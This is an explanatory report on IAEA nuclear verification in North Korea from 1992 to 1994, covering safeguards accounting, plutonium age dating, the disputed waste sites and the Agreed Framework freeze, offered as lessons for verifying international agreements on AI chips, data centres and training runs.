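# Lessons from nuclear verification with North Korea for agreements on AI and computing power

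## What was agreed with North Korea, and what does verification mean?

Between 1992 and 2009, North Korea accepted three successive arrangements under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked parts of its nuclear programme. All three broke down over refused access, unreported sites, and disputes about which side had to act first. Researchers have since proposed international limits on artificial intelligence, which would also need checking. Which of these failures would recur in an agreement limiting AI chips, data centres or AI training if one participating state did not want to cooperate?

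Verification means judging from evidence whether a state is keeping an agreement. North Korea is a hard case because it is a closed country and had run its main nuclear plants for years before the first inspections under the 1992 agreement. Inspectors therefore had to work out what it had done before they arrived, as well as monitor what it was doing. North Korea could also end their work by expelling them, as it did in 2002 and 2009.

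In AI, compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run models, and specialised chips supply it. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and developers measure its size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest runs take place in data centres, which house thousands of these chips with their power supply and cooling. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an example of a rule that states might want to check, under which any training run above a high compute threshold would need advance approval from an independent safety auditor. No publicly known international agreement of this kind with inspections is in force as of December 2026, so evidence about how inspections work in practice has to come from other fields. The nuclear field has by far the most. Baker counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with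 verification requirements, compared with two major ones in all other arms control since the Second World War.

### Two routes to a bomb

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is making the explosive material, and a state can do this in two ways. One is to run a reactor on uranium fuel, which produces plutonium as a by-product, and then chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel at a reprocessing plant. North Korea built both facilities at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (DPRK abbreviates the country's official name), a small graphite-moderated reactor began operating there in 1986, and construction of a reprocessing plant, officially the "Radiochemical Laboratory", started around 1987.

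The other way is to enrich uranium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* gives the share needed as typically 3 to 5 percent for a power reactor and about 90 percent for a bomb. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning a gaseous uranium compound in a cylinder at high speed, so that the heavier molecules press towards the wall and the lighter ones concentrate nearer the middle. One machine raises the share only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

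Uranium enrichment used to be as conspicuous as a reactor, but centrifuges made it much harder to detect. The older method, gaseous diffusion, achieved a separation factor of at most 1.004 per stage, where 1 means no separation. Even though the gains compound, a plant needed thousands of stages and enormous amounts of electricity. Centrifuges reach factors of 1.2 to 1.5, so 30 to 40 stages are enough for weapon-grade uranium, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp explained in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). A centrifuge plant is therefore smaller, and it draws about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a food-service building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Infrared imaging cannot detect it. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and nobody can detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away. Wood and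 colleagues concluded that finding a covert centrifuge plant is impractical unless one already knows where it is.

Plutonium production is harder to hide than enrichment. The Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* describes North Korea's reactors and reprocessing plant as large, identifiable facilities, and treats checking a freeze on enrichment as a different kind of problem. The best chance of detecting a centrifuge programme may come while a state is still buying what it needs to build one. The Federation of American Scientists points out that centrifuges require materials, parts and precision tools unusual enough for governments to watch the trade in them.

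A declared centrifuge plant is also a concern, because the machines that make reactor fuel can make bomb material. A plant sized to fuel one power reactor could produce enough for about twenty bombs a year. Wood and colleagues estimated that operators could begin switching to bomb material within days by feeding the enriched product back through the cascade.

North Korea now has both routes at Yongbyon, according to ABC News's *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. In August 2026 it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with photographs that state media had published of a visit by Kim Jong Un, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). Even at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched sites in the world, the agency used photographs that North Korea had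 chosen to release.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to check nuclear material. Their main legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The state first submits a declaration listing the amounts and locations of its nuclear material, and hands over design information for the plants that hold it. Plant operators then keep running accounts of stocks and flows, which the state forwards to the IAEA.

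The accounting resembles ordinary bookkeeping. If a store held 100 kilograms of uranium in January, received 20 and shipped out 15, inspectors should find 105 at the end of the year, give or take measurement error. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They cannot measure everything precisely, so they take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large theft from a few, and use more sensitive methods on a random sample to detect small thefts from many.

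The IAEA bases its detection goals on a "significant quantity", its estimate of how much material one weapon requires. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of that amount. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Baker reports that critics consider these quantities too large and think half or even an eighth as much might be enough for a weapon.

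Seals and cameras reduce the need to measure again. After counting the fuel rods in a store, an inspector closes it with a tamper-indicating seal and leaves a camera running. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage shows no entry, the old count still holds. If somebody cuts the seal or switches off the camera, the inspectors can no longer rely on that count and have to recount whatever is still there.

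The IAEA uses ad hoc inspections to check a state's first report of its nuclear material, and routine inspections, by far the most common type, to track the material after that. Routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" through which nuclear material should pass. The agency may request a special inspection, which can go beyond these points, when it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate for its task.

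The IAEA's own penalties are limited to minor steps such as suspending technical assistance. When an anomaly persists, the agency asks the state to explain it. If it gets no satisfactory explanation, its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Board can do this when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone into a bomb, even without proof that some has. Baker notes, however, that in practice the agency seems to reserve referral for cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations.

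### Correctness and completeness

All of this works well for testing whether a declaration is true, but much less well for testing whether the state left something out. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history of safeguards reform from two American national laboratories, uses the standard terms for these two tests. A declaration is "correct" if everything on it is accounted for, and "complete" if no undeclared material or activity exists.

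Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by working through a finite list of sites. Clean results at all of them do not establish that the declaration is complete, because that would mean nothing was left out anywhere in the country. To test completeness, somebody first has to find a reason for suspicion, and inspectors then have to resolve it on the ground. Baker argues that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for the first step, because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites.

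Correctness and completeness are connected, however. A state that hides material has to file accounts that agree with one another and with the physical traces at its declared plants, and the more detail it must supply, the easier it is to catch a false entry. In 1992, samples from a declared plant in North Korea gave the first sign of undeclared plutonium. The IAEA never settled the matter, and according to its fact sheet, it has never been able to verify that North Korea's initial report was correct or that it was complete.

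The IAEA took on a similar task in South Africa at almost the same time. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after running enrichment plants outside safeguards for years and secretly building and then dismantling six nuclear weapons. Its first report did not mention the weapons, but the government let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary and take environmental samples. They looked into a nuclear test shaft hidden under a concrete pad in the Kalahari Desert, and Rosenthal and colleagues credit the agency's questions about such finds with contributing to South Africa's decision to disclose the programme in 1993. After that, inspectors could also interview former managers and workers. An inspectorate can therefore make real progress in establishing whether a declaration is complete, even when the first one omits a great deal, but South Africa's government had already given up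 its weapons and was cooperating with inspectors.

### Iraq in 1991 and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA was formally responsible for completeness from the start. The model agreement that its Board approved in 1971 gives it the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. But the procedures in the agreement's second half were much narrower. They confined inspectors to strategic points at declared facilities and left uranium mines and ore processing largely outside the system. Under the standard terms, a state did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it.

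Rosenthal and colleagues give several reasons for this. Member states disagreed about how intrusive inspections of their own industries should be, and their compromises left gaps. Resources were limited, and in 1970 it made sense to focus them on the material closest to weapon use. Governments may also have assumed that intelligence services would detect cheating and tell the IAEA where to look. The text provided for special inspections, but officials came to regard them as confrontational. Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one, at the Romanian government's request.

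Iraq showed what these limits allowed. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited three declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had separated plutonium and worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Iraq also had larger plants elsewhere, including two for enriching uranium with electromagnets and an unfinished one for centrifuges. Some of the concealment was legal. Iraq did not have to report the more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate it had produced at home, because the material was not yet pure enough for the reporting rules to apply, and it did not yet have to declare several unfinished plants.

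The inspectors made these discoveries in a defeated country, with foreign intelligence guiding them to sites, so Iraq is poor evidence for what ordinary inspections can find. At least one government had suspected the enrichment plant at Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up that suspicion under its normal powers.

The IAEA made some changes within its existing authority. From 1992 it asked states for design information as soon as they decided to build a plant. The larger change came in May 1997, when the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. Under the Protocol, a state reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can enter any building on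 a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting there. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. The state may reply that it cannot provide access to such a location, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

Baker found no known major failure where a state had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, whereas safeguards agreements alone repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it would not include a secret plant that nobody has found. The Protocol is also voluntary, so states with something to hide can stay out. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states had both agreements in force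 at the end of 2024, and 47 had only a safeguards agreement. North Korea never brought an Additional Protocol into force.

### The arrangements with North Korea

The United States negotiated the 1994 agreement directly with North Korea. The agreements of 2005 to 2008 came out of the Six-Party Talks, which also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The main sources for the first three rows below are the IAEA's fact sheet and Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*. Carlson headed Australia's safeguards office for 21 years.

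| Arrangement | What the parties promised | Who checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 safeguards agreement | North Korea: safeguards on all its nuclear material | IAEA | North Korea refused a special inspection; the Board found non-compliance in April 1993 |
| 1994 Agreed Framework | North Korea: freeze and later dismantle its plutonium facilities. United States: arrange two power reactors, supply fuel oil | IAEA, with a continuous presence at Yongbyon | After US accusations of secret enrichment, oil deliveries stopped; North Korea lifted the freeze and expelled inspectors in December 2002 |
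| 2005–2008 Six-Party agreements | North Korea: shut down and disable Yongbyon, eventually give up its weapons. Others: economic aid, security guarantees | IAEA, at five facilities | Talks stalled over verification; North Korea ended cooperation in April 2009 |
| 2012 "Leap Day" deal | North Korea: pause nuclear and long-range missile tests, and enrichment at Yongbyon. United States: food aid | IAEA was to return but never did | Collapsed after a North Korean rocket launch in April 2012 |
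| 2019 Hanoi summit | No agreement; North Korea offered to close Yongbyon plants for sanctions relief | Nobody | Talks broke up |

The later agreements let inspectors check less than the first one did. The 1992 agreement covered all nuclear material in the country. The 1994 freeze covered only five facilities, four at Yongbyon and an unfinished reactor at Taechon. Carlson notes that the IAEA had no authority to verify anything elsewhere until a significant portion of the promised reactor project was complete. The 2007 freeze applied to the same five facilities, but this time North Korea did not let the IAEA apply safeguards at the Yongbyon facilities that kept running. Neither freeze agreement mentioned undeclared sites, so inspectors could not have gone looking for a hidden enrichment plant in those years.

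## Why could the 1992 declaration not be verified?

The 1992 safeguards agreement broke down within a year, after the IAEA found that its samples contradicted North Korea's declaration and asked to see two sites where it might find the reason. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (INFCIRC/419, 1993) is the fullest record of the dispute and reprints many of the letters between the two sides.

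### One campaign, 90 grams

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, nearly five years after the NPT's deadline, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an extract from the IAEA's published history. North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May. Until then the IAEA had officially known only about a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly. The report added a fuel fabrication plant, the graphite reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction, and the Radiochemical Laboratory.

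Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, toured the plants later that month. Officials told him that the Radiochemical Laboratory had separated plutonium in only one "campaign", in the spring of 1990, using damaged fuel rods from the graphite reactor. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, reports that the rods had contained about 130 grams of plutonium, and that the operators recovered about 90 grams and lost the rest in waste and equipment. That would have taken about 70 of the reactor's roughly 7,700 rods.

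North Korea volunteered this information. American intelligence had not detected the reprocessing, according to 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea*. The officials also gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any site in the country, declared or not. Blix told the Security Council in April 1993 that the inspectors had received much cooperation at first, and that errors in initial reports are common and closer investigation usually clears them up (IAEA 1993).

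North Korea's claim that it had separated plutonium in a single campaign was easy to test. If it was true, all the freshly separated plutonium in the plant would be about two years old, and the product, the equipment residues and the waste would all match one lot of fuel.

Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium, material left in the process equipment and several kinds of waste. They also wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The most radioactive waste was hard to reach and the plant had no proper means of sampling it, so the technicians improvised. North Korean officials said some technicians received excessive doses of radiation. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria analysed the samples together with affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States.

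### How a laboratory dates plutonium

Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes any americium already present. New americium then builds up in the purified plutonium at a known rate, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Fitzgerald and Inn, in *How Old Is It?*, call this an excellent chronometer.

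Suppose a batch contains N atoms of plutonium-241 and no americium at the moment of separation. The decay constant is ln 2 divided by 14.3, or about 0.0485 per year. After t years, N × e^(−0.0485t) atoms of plutonium-241 remain, and N × (1 − e^(−0.0485t)) have become americium. Dividing the americium by the remaining plutonium-241 gives:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485t) − 1

The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which has a half-life of more than 400 years and makes almost no difference here. For samples analysed in mid-1992, it predicts the following values:

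| Year of separation | Age of the plutonium | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 year | 0.05 |
| 1990 | 2 years | 0.10 |
| 1989 | 3 years | 0.16 |

If North Korea had run only the 1990 campaign, every sample should have had a ratio of about 0.10. Residues with a ratio of 0.05 would point to another campaign a year later, and residues at 0.16 to one a year earlier. Albright reports that the IAEA's measurements were consistent with separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

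The size of the batch cancels out of the dating formula, so a speck of plutonium on a cloth is enough to date a campaign. For the same reason, the speck cannot show how much plutonium the campaign produced.

The method works only if the laboratory can measure each batch separately. A sample with equal amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 would have an average ratio of about 0.10 and look like a single batch from 1990. The IAEA used a technique, developed for Iraq after the Gulf War, that could analyse particles containing as little as a few femtograms of plutonium (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram). Particles that small are more likely to come from one batch.

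Americium measurements can also make plutonium look older than it is, if the original separation left some americium behind. The North Korean operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other. To check this, inspectors took samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistency. Albright concludes that the results were open to dispute, though the IAEA was confident in them.

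### Two gloves that did not match

The isotopes of plutonium provided a separate test, which solvents could not have distorted because isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical processing. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-240. Plutonium from one lot of fuel should therefore contain the same share of plutonium-240 throughout the plant. The share in the waste and the glove boxes differed from that in the plutonium North Korea had presented, so the plant had apparently processed other fuel as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea declared, which again suggested more plutonium.

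Blix compared the declared plutonium and waste to two gloves that do not match. The mismatch suggested that there was other plutonium and other waste that North Korea had not declared.

North Korea offered two explanations for the discrepancies. Its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium from research reactor fuel in 1975, and it said that waste from this work had mixed with the newer waste. It also said that the IAEA had not properly accounted for uneven irradiation in the reactor, where the pattern of control rods had suppressed the reaction on one side. Some American and IAEA officials thought that these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies if they accepted North Korea's version of how the reactor had run, but North Korea supplied few operating records to support that version. The 1975 work is also a poor explanation for the glove boxes, because it took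 place in a different laboratory more than a decade before construction of the reprocessing plant began.

The samples were therefore strong evidence that, contrary to the declaration, the plant had processed more than one lot of fuel in more than one campaign. But inspectors could tell almost nothing from them about how much plutonium was undeclared. They considered two possible sources for the extra fuel. If it came from the research reactor, the undeclared plutonium would amount to a few tens of grams at most, which would be a reporting violation but not enough for a bomb. If it came from the graphite reactor, there could be several kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it could not exclude additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

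### The suspected waste sites

Waste was the obvious thing to check, because a state can hide plutonium far more easily than the waste from separating it. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit two sites at Yongbyon that the agency suspected were connected with waste. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other was a building under military control, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. The officials saw a single storey containing some military equipment, and their hosts told them there was no other. They carried no instruments that could have detected a basement.

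The IAEA later received American satellite pictures of the building. Early pictures showed two storeys, but in later ones somebody had pushed earth up around the lower storey, so only the upper one was visible. The pictures also showed two trenches that had run between the building and the Radiochemical Laboratory, possibly for pipes.

Another set of pictures showed an open-air site across the road from a waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors. The site had a pattern of round and square holes in concrete, typical of waste sites beside Soviet-supplied research reactors, and Blix said that it closely resembled one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. In later pictures, the site was covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs, and the road was gone. Blix dated this work to the autumn of 1992, after inspections had begun, but a US official told Albright that the site was camouflaged shortly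 before they began.

The camouflage was suspicious, but it did not show what was underneath, so inspectors needed samples from both sites. The open-air site seemed to belong to the research reactor, and samples from it might have supported the more innocent scenario of a few tens of grams of plutonium. The building with the trenches mattered more for determining whether North Korea had kilograms.

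At a meeting in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 1992, Blix first asked informally for North Korea's Minister of Atomic Energy, Choi Hak Gun, to let officials see the sites under the standing invitation. The North Koreans replied that taking samples would not be normal on such a visit, but did not refuse. Senior IAEA officials went to Pyongyang in January, and an inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in talks there but obtained neither access nor adequate records. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites, along with records of past operations and waste. The IAEA had never requested a special inspection of an undeclared site before.

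Article 73(b) of the agreement, on special inspections, gave him grounds to ask. Article 77 provided for access to additional locations "in agreement with" the state and sent disputes to arbitration. But Article 18 let the Board of Governors demand action without waiting for arbitration if it judged the matter essential and urgent. The Board did so on 25 February, without a vote, after seeing the satellite pictures in closed session. North Korea then had a clear legal duty to open the sites, but inspectors still could not enter unless it let them in.

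### North Korea's objections

North Korea's main objection was that the sites were military and had no nuclear role. The IAEA answered that military status could not exempt a site if there was reason to think it relevant to safeguards. It said it was interested only in the purpose and use of the space under the building's floor, and it offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets without weakening the inspection or the sampling. North Korea would not discuss a special inspection.

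North Korea also objected that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party, the United States. In its statement of 12 March 1993, it argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage and lead to demands to inspect one military site after another. Its Foreign Ministry called the satellite pictures forgeries and denied that the agreement allowed the IAEA to use a third country's intelligence, in a memorandum transmitted with *Letter Dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1994).

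The IAEA replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not then ignore information about where the missing waste might be. This was a good legal answer, because Article 73(b) depends on whether the state's own information is adequate, and the samples had already shown that it was not. The charge of forgery was weak, since the memorandum supported it with a Japanese news report from 1990, two years older than the pictures from autumn 1992. But the worry about espionage had some basis, because the samples could not show where to look, and the IAEA chose the sites with the help of pictures from a country that North Korea regarded as a wartime enemy.

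North Korea also accused IAEA officials of bias, alleging that they passed confidential inspection results to the United States and ignored American nuclear weapons in South Korea. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a former CIA analyst's account, American technical help in evaluating the samples allowed the IAEA to uncover the inconsistencies. That help does not show that the results were wrong, and European laboratories had also worked on the samples.

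The safeguards agreement covered nuclear material under North Korea's control and gave the IAEA no authority over American bases in South Korea. The United States had decided in late 1991 to withdraw its nuclear weapons from the South, but North Korea dismissed the announcement as a trick and complained that the proposed inspection of the bases had never taken place. North Korea was being asked to open its own military sites but had no means of checking the American withdrawal.

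The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) reports that, in consultations in Pyongyang in September 1993, North Korea demanded that the IAEA apologise, cancel its resolutions and hold the responsible staff to account before the two sides discussed anything else. Blix had already called the accusations of bias unfair and pointed out that the February resolution had passed without a vote.

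### The withdrawal notice and the partial inspections

The United States and South Korea resumed their annual Team Spirit military exercise in March 1993. North Korea declared a "state of semi-war" and told the IAEA on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors in those circumstances. Two days later it announced it was leaving the NPT, citing both the exercise and the demand for a special inspection. The treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it considers its supreme interests at risk.

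Blix replied that the safeguards agreement stayed in force during the notice period. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

The two sides disagreed about what the suspension meant. The IAEA held that North Korea was still a full party to the treaty and that the entire safeguards agreement applied. North Korea claimed a "unique status" under which it would accept only what it called continuity of safeguards, meaning checks that nobody had diverted nuclear material since February 1993. Any wider inspections would depend on its talks with Washington.

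In May and August 1993, inspectors could do little beyond servicing cameras and seals at two facilities. But when they later examined the Radiochemical Laboratory, they found broken seals and periods when the cameras had not been running, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994). Blix told the Board in December 1993 that the system no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the declared plants.

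North Korea agreed to a detailed list of inspection activities in February 1994, but when inspectors arrived in March, it would not let them take new swipes in the glove-box area. According to the memorandum that Pak transmitted, it refused because swipes there would test the original declaration, and it expected the IAEA to use the results to "frame up" more inconsistencies. It offered a liquid sample instead, which it considered sufficient to show that nobody had diverted any material. North Korea was willing to let the IAEA check recent activity at the plant, but not gather more evidence about the years before 1992.

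### The American estimate of 1993

Because no one had measured the missing plutonium, American analysts tried to estimate how much the reactor could have produced. They knew it had shut down for a time in 1989. Defense Secretary Les Aspin said the shutdown had lasted 100 days, though a US official later put it at closer to 70. North Korea might have used the shutdown to replace some or all of the fuel.

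Albright's calculation shows how much such estimates depended on assumptions. The reactor held about 50 tonnes of fuel. Judging by similar British reactors, one unloading machine could have replaced roughly half of it in 70 days, and two machines perhaps all of it. The isotopes in the IAEA's samples implied that each tonne of fuel contained 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. The unloaded fuel would therefore have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, of which 6 to 13 kilograms would have remained after a 10 percent loss in reprocessing.

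The upper end assumes that all the fuel had received as much irradiation as the sampled material. The reactor would have had to run at the equivalent of full power for about 55 percent of the time since 1986 for the core to contain 14 kilograms of plutonium by 1989. But a US official told Albright that the reactor had worked poorly for its first year and a half. If average irradiation matched another, lower US figure, the entire core contained only about 10 kilograms.

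In a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal assessment, completed in November 1993, the American intelligence agencies judged that there was a "better than even" chance that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons. According to 38 North, the estimate put North Korea's separated plutonium at 12 to 13 kilograms, while Deseret News' *Dilemma Deepens over N. Korea's Nuclear Status* (1993) reported "as much as 12 kilograms". Almost every agency supported the judgement, including the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it found the data unpersuasive.

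Some senior officials also called the estimate a worst case, based on what North Korea could have produced rather than on proof of what it had. Froscher recounts that three people who worked on the policy later described it as "precision without accuracy". The criticism seems fair, because 12 to 13 kilograms is at the very top of Albright's range. North Korea could have produced that much only if nearly everything had gone well, from running the reactor to unloading the fuel and separating the plutonium.

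NRDC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* lists later plutonium estimates of 6 to 8 kilograms by the State Department, 8 to 9 by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and up to 24 by some South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts. According to 38 North, subsequent work at the American national laboratories raised doubts about whether North Korea had obtained enough for even one bomb. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* notes that official American statements in late 2001 and late 2002 asserted that North Korea had one or two weapons, but in January 2003 the CIA went back to saying that the North had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two.

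### The unloading of the reactor in 1994

The fuel in the reactor could have shown whether North Korea had replaced the core in 1989. North Korea said that, apart from the damaged rods, this was still the original fuel from 1986. If so, it had been irradiated for up to eight years, while replacement fuel would have been irradiated for at most five.

Inspectors could not tell a rod's age from its reading alone, because fuel at the centre of a core receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge. A rod with a low reading might be new, or it might be old and from the edge. The IAEA therefore wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions as they came out of the core, and secure them for later measurement. It had sent North Korea its requirements in February 1993.

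On 19 April 1994 North Korea announced that it would refuel the reactor soon, and on 12 May it told the IAEA that the work had begun. Blix sent a team to negotiate, but by 27 May almost half the fuel was out of the reactor. North Korea had said that unloading would take about two months, but it took closer to one. North Korea used two machines and, according to an IAEA official, worked around the clock.

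The IAEA proposed three ways of preserving the evidence and said there was no technical or safety reason to reject any of them. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, from the storage pond. By then nobody could have established where in the core each rod had been, and the IAEA said the measurements would be meaningless. In early June Blix reported that the chance to select the rods had been irreversibly lost.

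North Korea's haste in unloading the fuel is consistent with an attempt to hide an earlier unloading. It is also consistent with the country's position since 1993 that its past activities were a matter for negotiation with the United States, where uncertainty about its plutonium gave it leverage. Inspectors watched the later part of the unloading and kept the storage pond under seals and cameras, and in September the IAEA was reasonably confident that nobody had diverted the unloaded rods. However, it could no longer use them to find out what had happened in 1989.

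The reactor's graphite blocks may still hold other physical evidence, because neutrons change trace elements in the graphite and the blocks stay in place when operators replace the fuel. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) identifies which isotopes inspectors should measure in the graphite to estimate the reactor's lifetime plutonium production. It estimates North Korea's 2020 stock at about 40 kilograms if the country did not unload the core before 1994, and about 46 if it did. Each figure has an uncertainty of 8 kilograms or more, so the question from 1992 now accounts for only a small part of outsiders' uncertainty about the stock.

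Reprocessing waste could provide another check. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, simulated a tank containing mixed waste from every core up to 2018. They created one set of data with a full unloading in 1989 and one without, then tested whether a statistical model could tell them apart. It favoured the correct history both times. The simulation did not consider a partial unloading, which is one of the likelier possibilities. It also assumed that all the waste had gone into a single tank, that inspectors could sample the tank and that nobody had tampered with the contents. North Korea did not let the IAEA monitor its liquid waste tanks under the 1994 freeze, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

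## What did the 1994 freeze verify, and how did it end?

By June 1994 North Korea had just unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for four or five bombs. The United States was seeking sanctions at the UN and considering reinforcements for its troops in South Korea. Froscher recounts that former President Jimmy Carter then met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang and reported that Kim would freeze the programme in return for high-level talks. Those talks produced the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. It stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, but it postponed resolving the dispute over the 1992 declaration and gave inspectors no way to look for uranium enrichment.

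### The bargain

The *Agreed Framework* (1994), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, gave North Korea one month to freeze its reactors and related plants. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, totaling about 2,000 megawatts, by a "target date" of 2003. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy it was giving up. North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants only when both new reactors were complete.

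Light-water reactors run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import. American officials argued that this would give the United States some leverage over how the reactors were used. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2002), a briefing for the US Congress, reports the objection that North Korea could extract plutonium from the first load of fuel before anyone cut off the next.

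A single clause of the agreement covered the 1992 declaration. It required North Korea to come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement when "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, "but before delivery of key nuclear components". Full compliance included any steps the IAEA considered necessary to verify the declaration. A supply contract of December 1995 defined the "significant portion" as the first reactor's containment structure, turbine building and other auxiliary buildings. North Korea could therefore keep inspectors away from evidence about its past nuclear activities until most of the first reactor's buildings were in place.

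Critics in the United States objected that North Korea had renegotiated its treaty obligations and could now withhold information that every other member had to provide. American officials answered that North Korea would not give way on this point. It regarded the delay as leverage to make the United States keep its promises. The officials said that if North Korea broke its own promises, it would be left with some oil and the "empty shells" of two reactors.

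The American negotiators were also more worried about the plutonium North Korea could produce in the future than about what it had already separated. The highest estimates of what it had separated before 1992 were a few tens of kilograms. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said that the two unfinished reactors could together produce about 200 kilograms a year, enough for nearly 30 bombs. On those figures, stopping the reactors mattered more than finding out how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, provided that this could still be done later.

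### How inspectors monitored the freeze

The IAEA had not signed the Agreed Framework, so the Security Council asked it to monitor the freeze. Inspectors visited the five facilities in late November 1994. They confirmed that the reactor, the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant had shut down, and that construction of the two larger reactors had stopped. The agency then kept inspectors in the country continuously until the end of 2002.

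GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) describes how IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. They relied mainly on tamper-indicating seals, which they placed on equipment throughout the three plants and checked often. Video cameras covered other areas. Where North Korea would not allow seals, inspectors could visit on 20 to 60 minutes' notice. Operators could move nuclear material or do maintenance only under IAEA observation or other arrangements with the agency.

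At the two construction sites, inspectors photographed everything at the start and came back a few times a year to take new pictures and compare them. This method suited the task because any major progress on a large reactor visibly changes the site.

The operation was small. According to a January 2003 IAEA account, two inspectors worked together on missions of about two weeks, and 15 cameras recorded around the clock. The inspectors usually told their hosts the evening before which facilities they would visit, but they also made surprise inspections.

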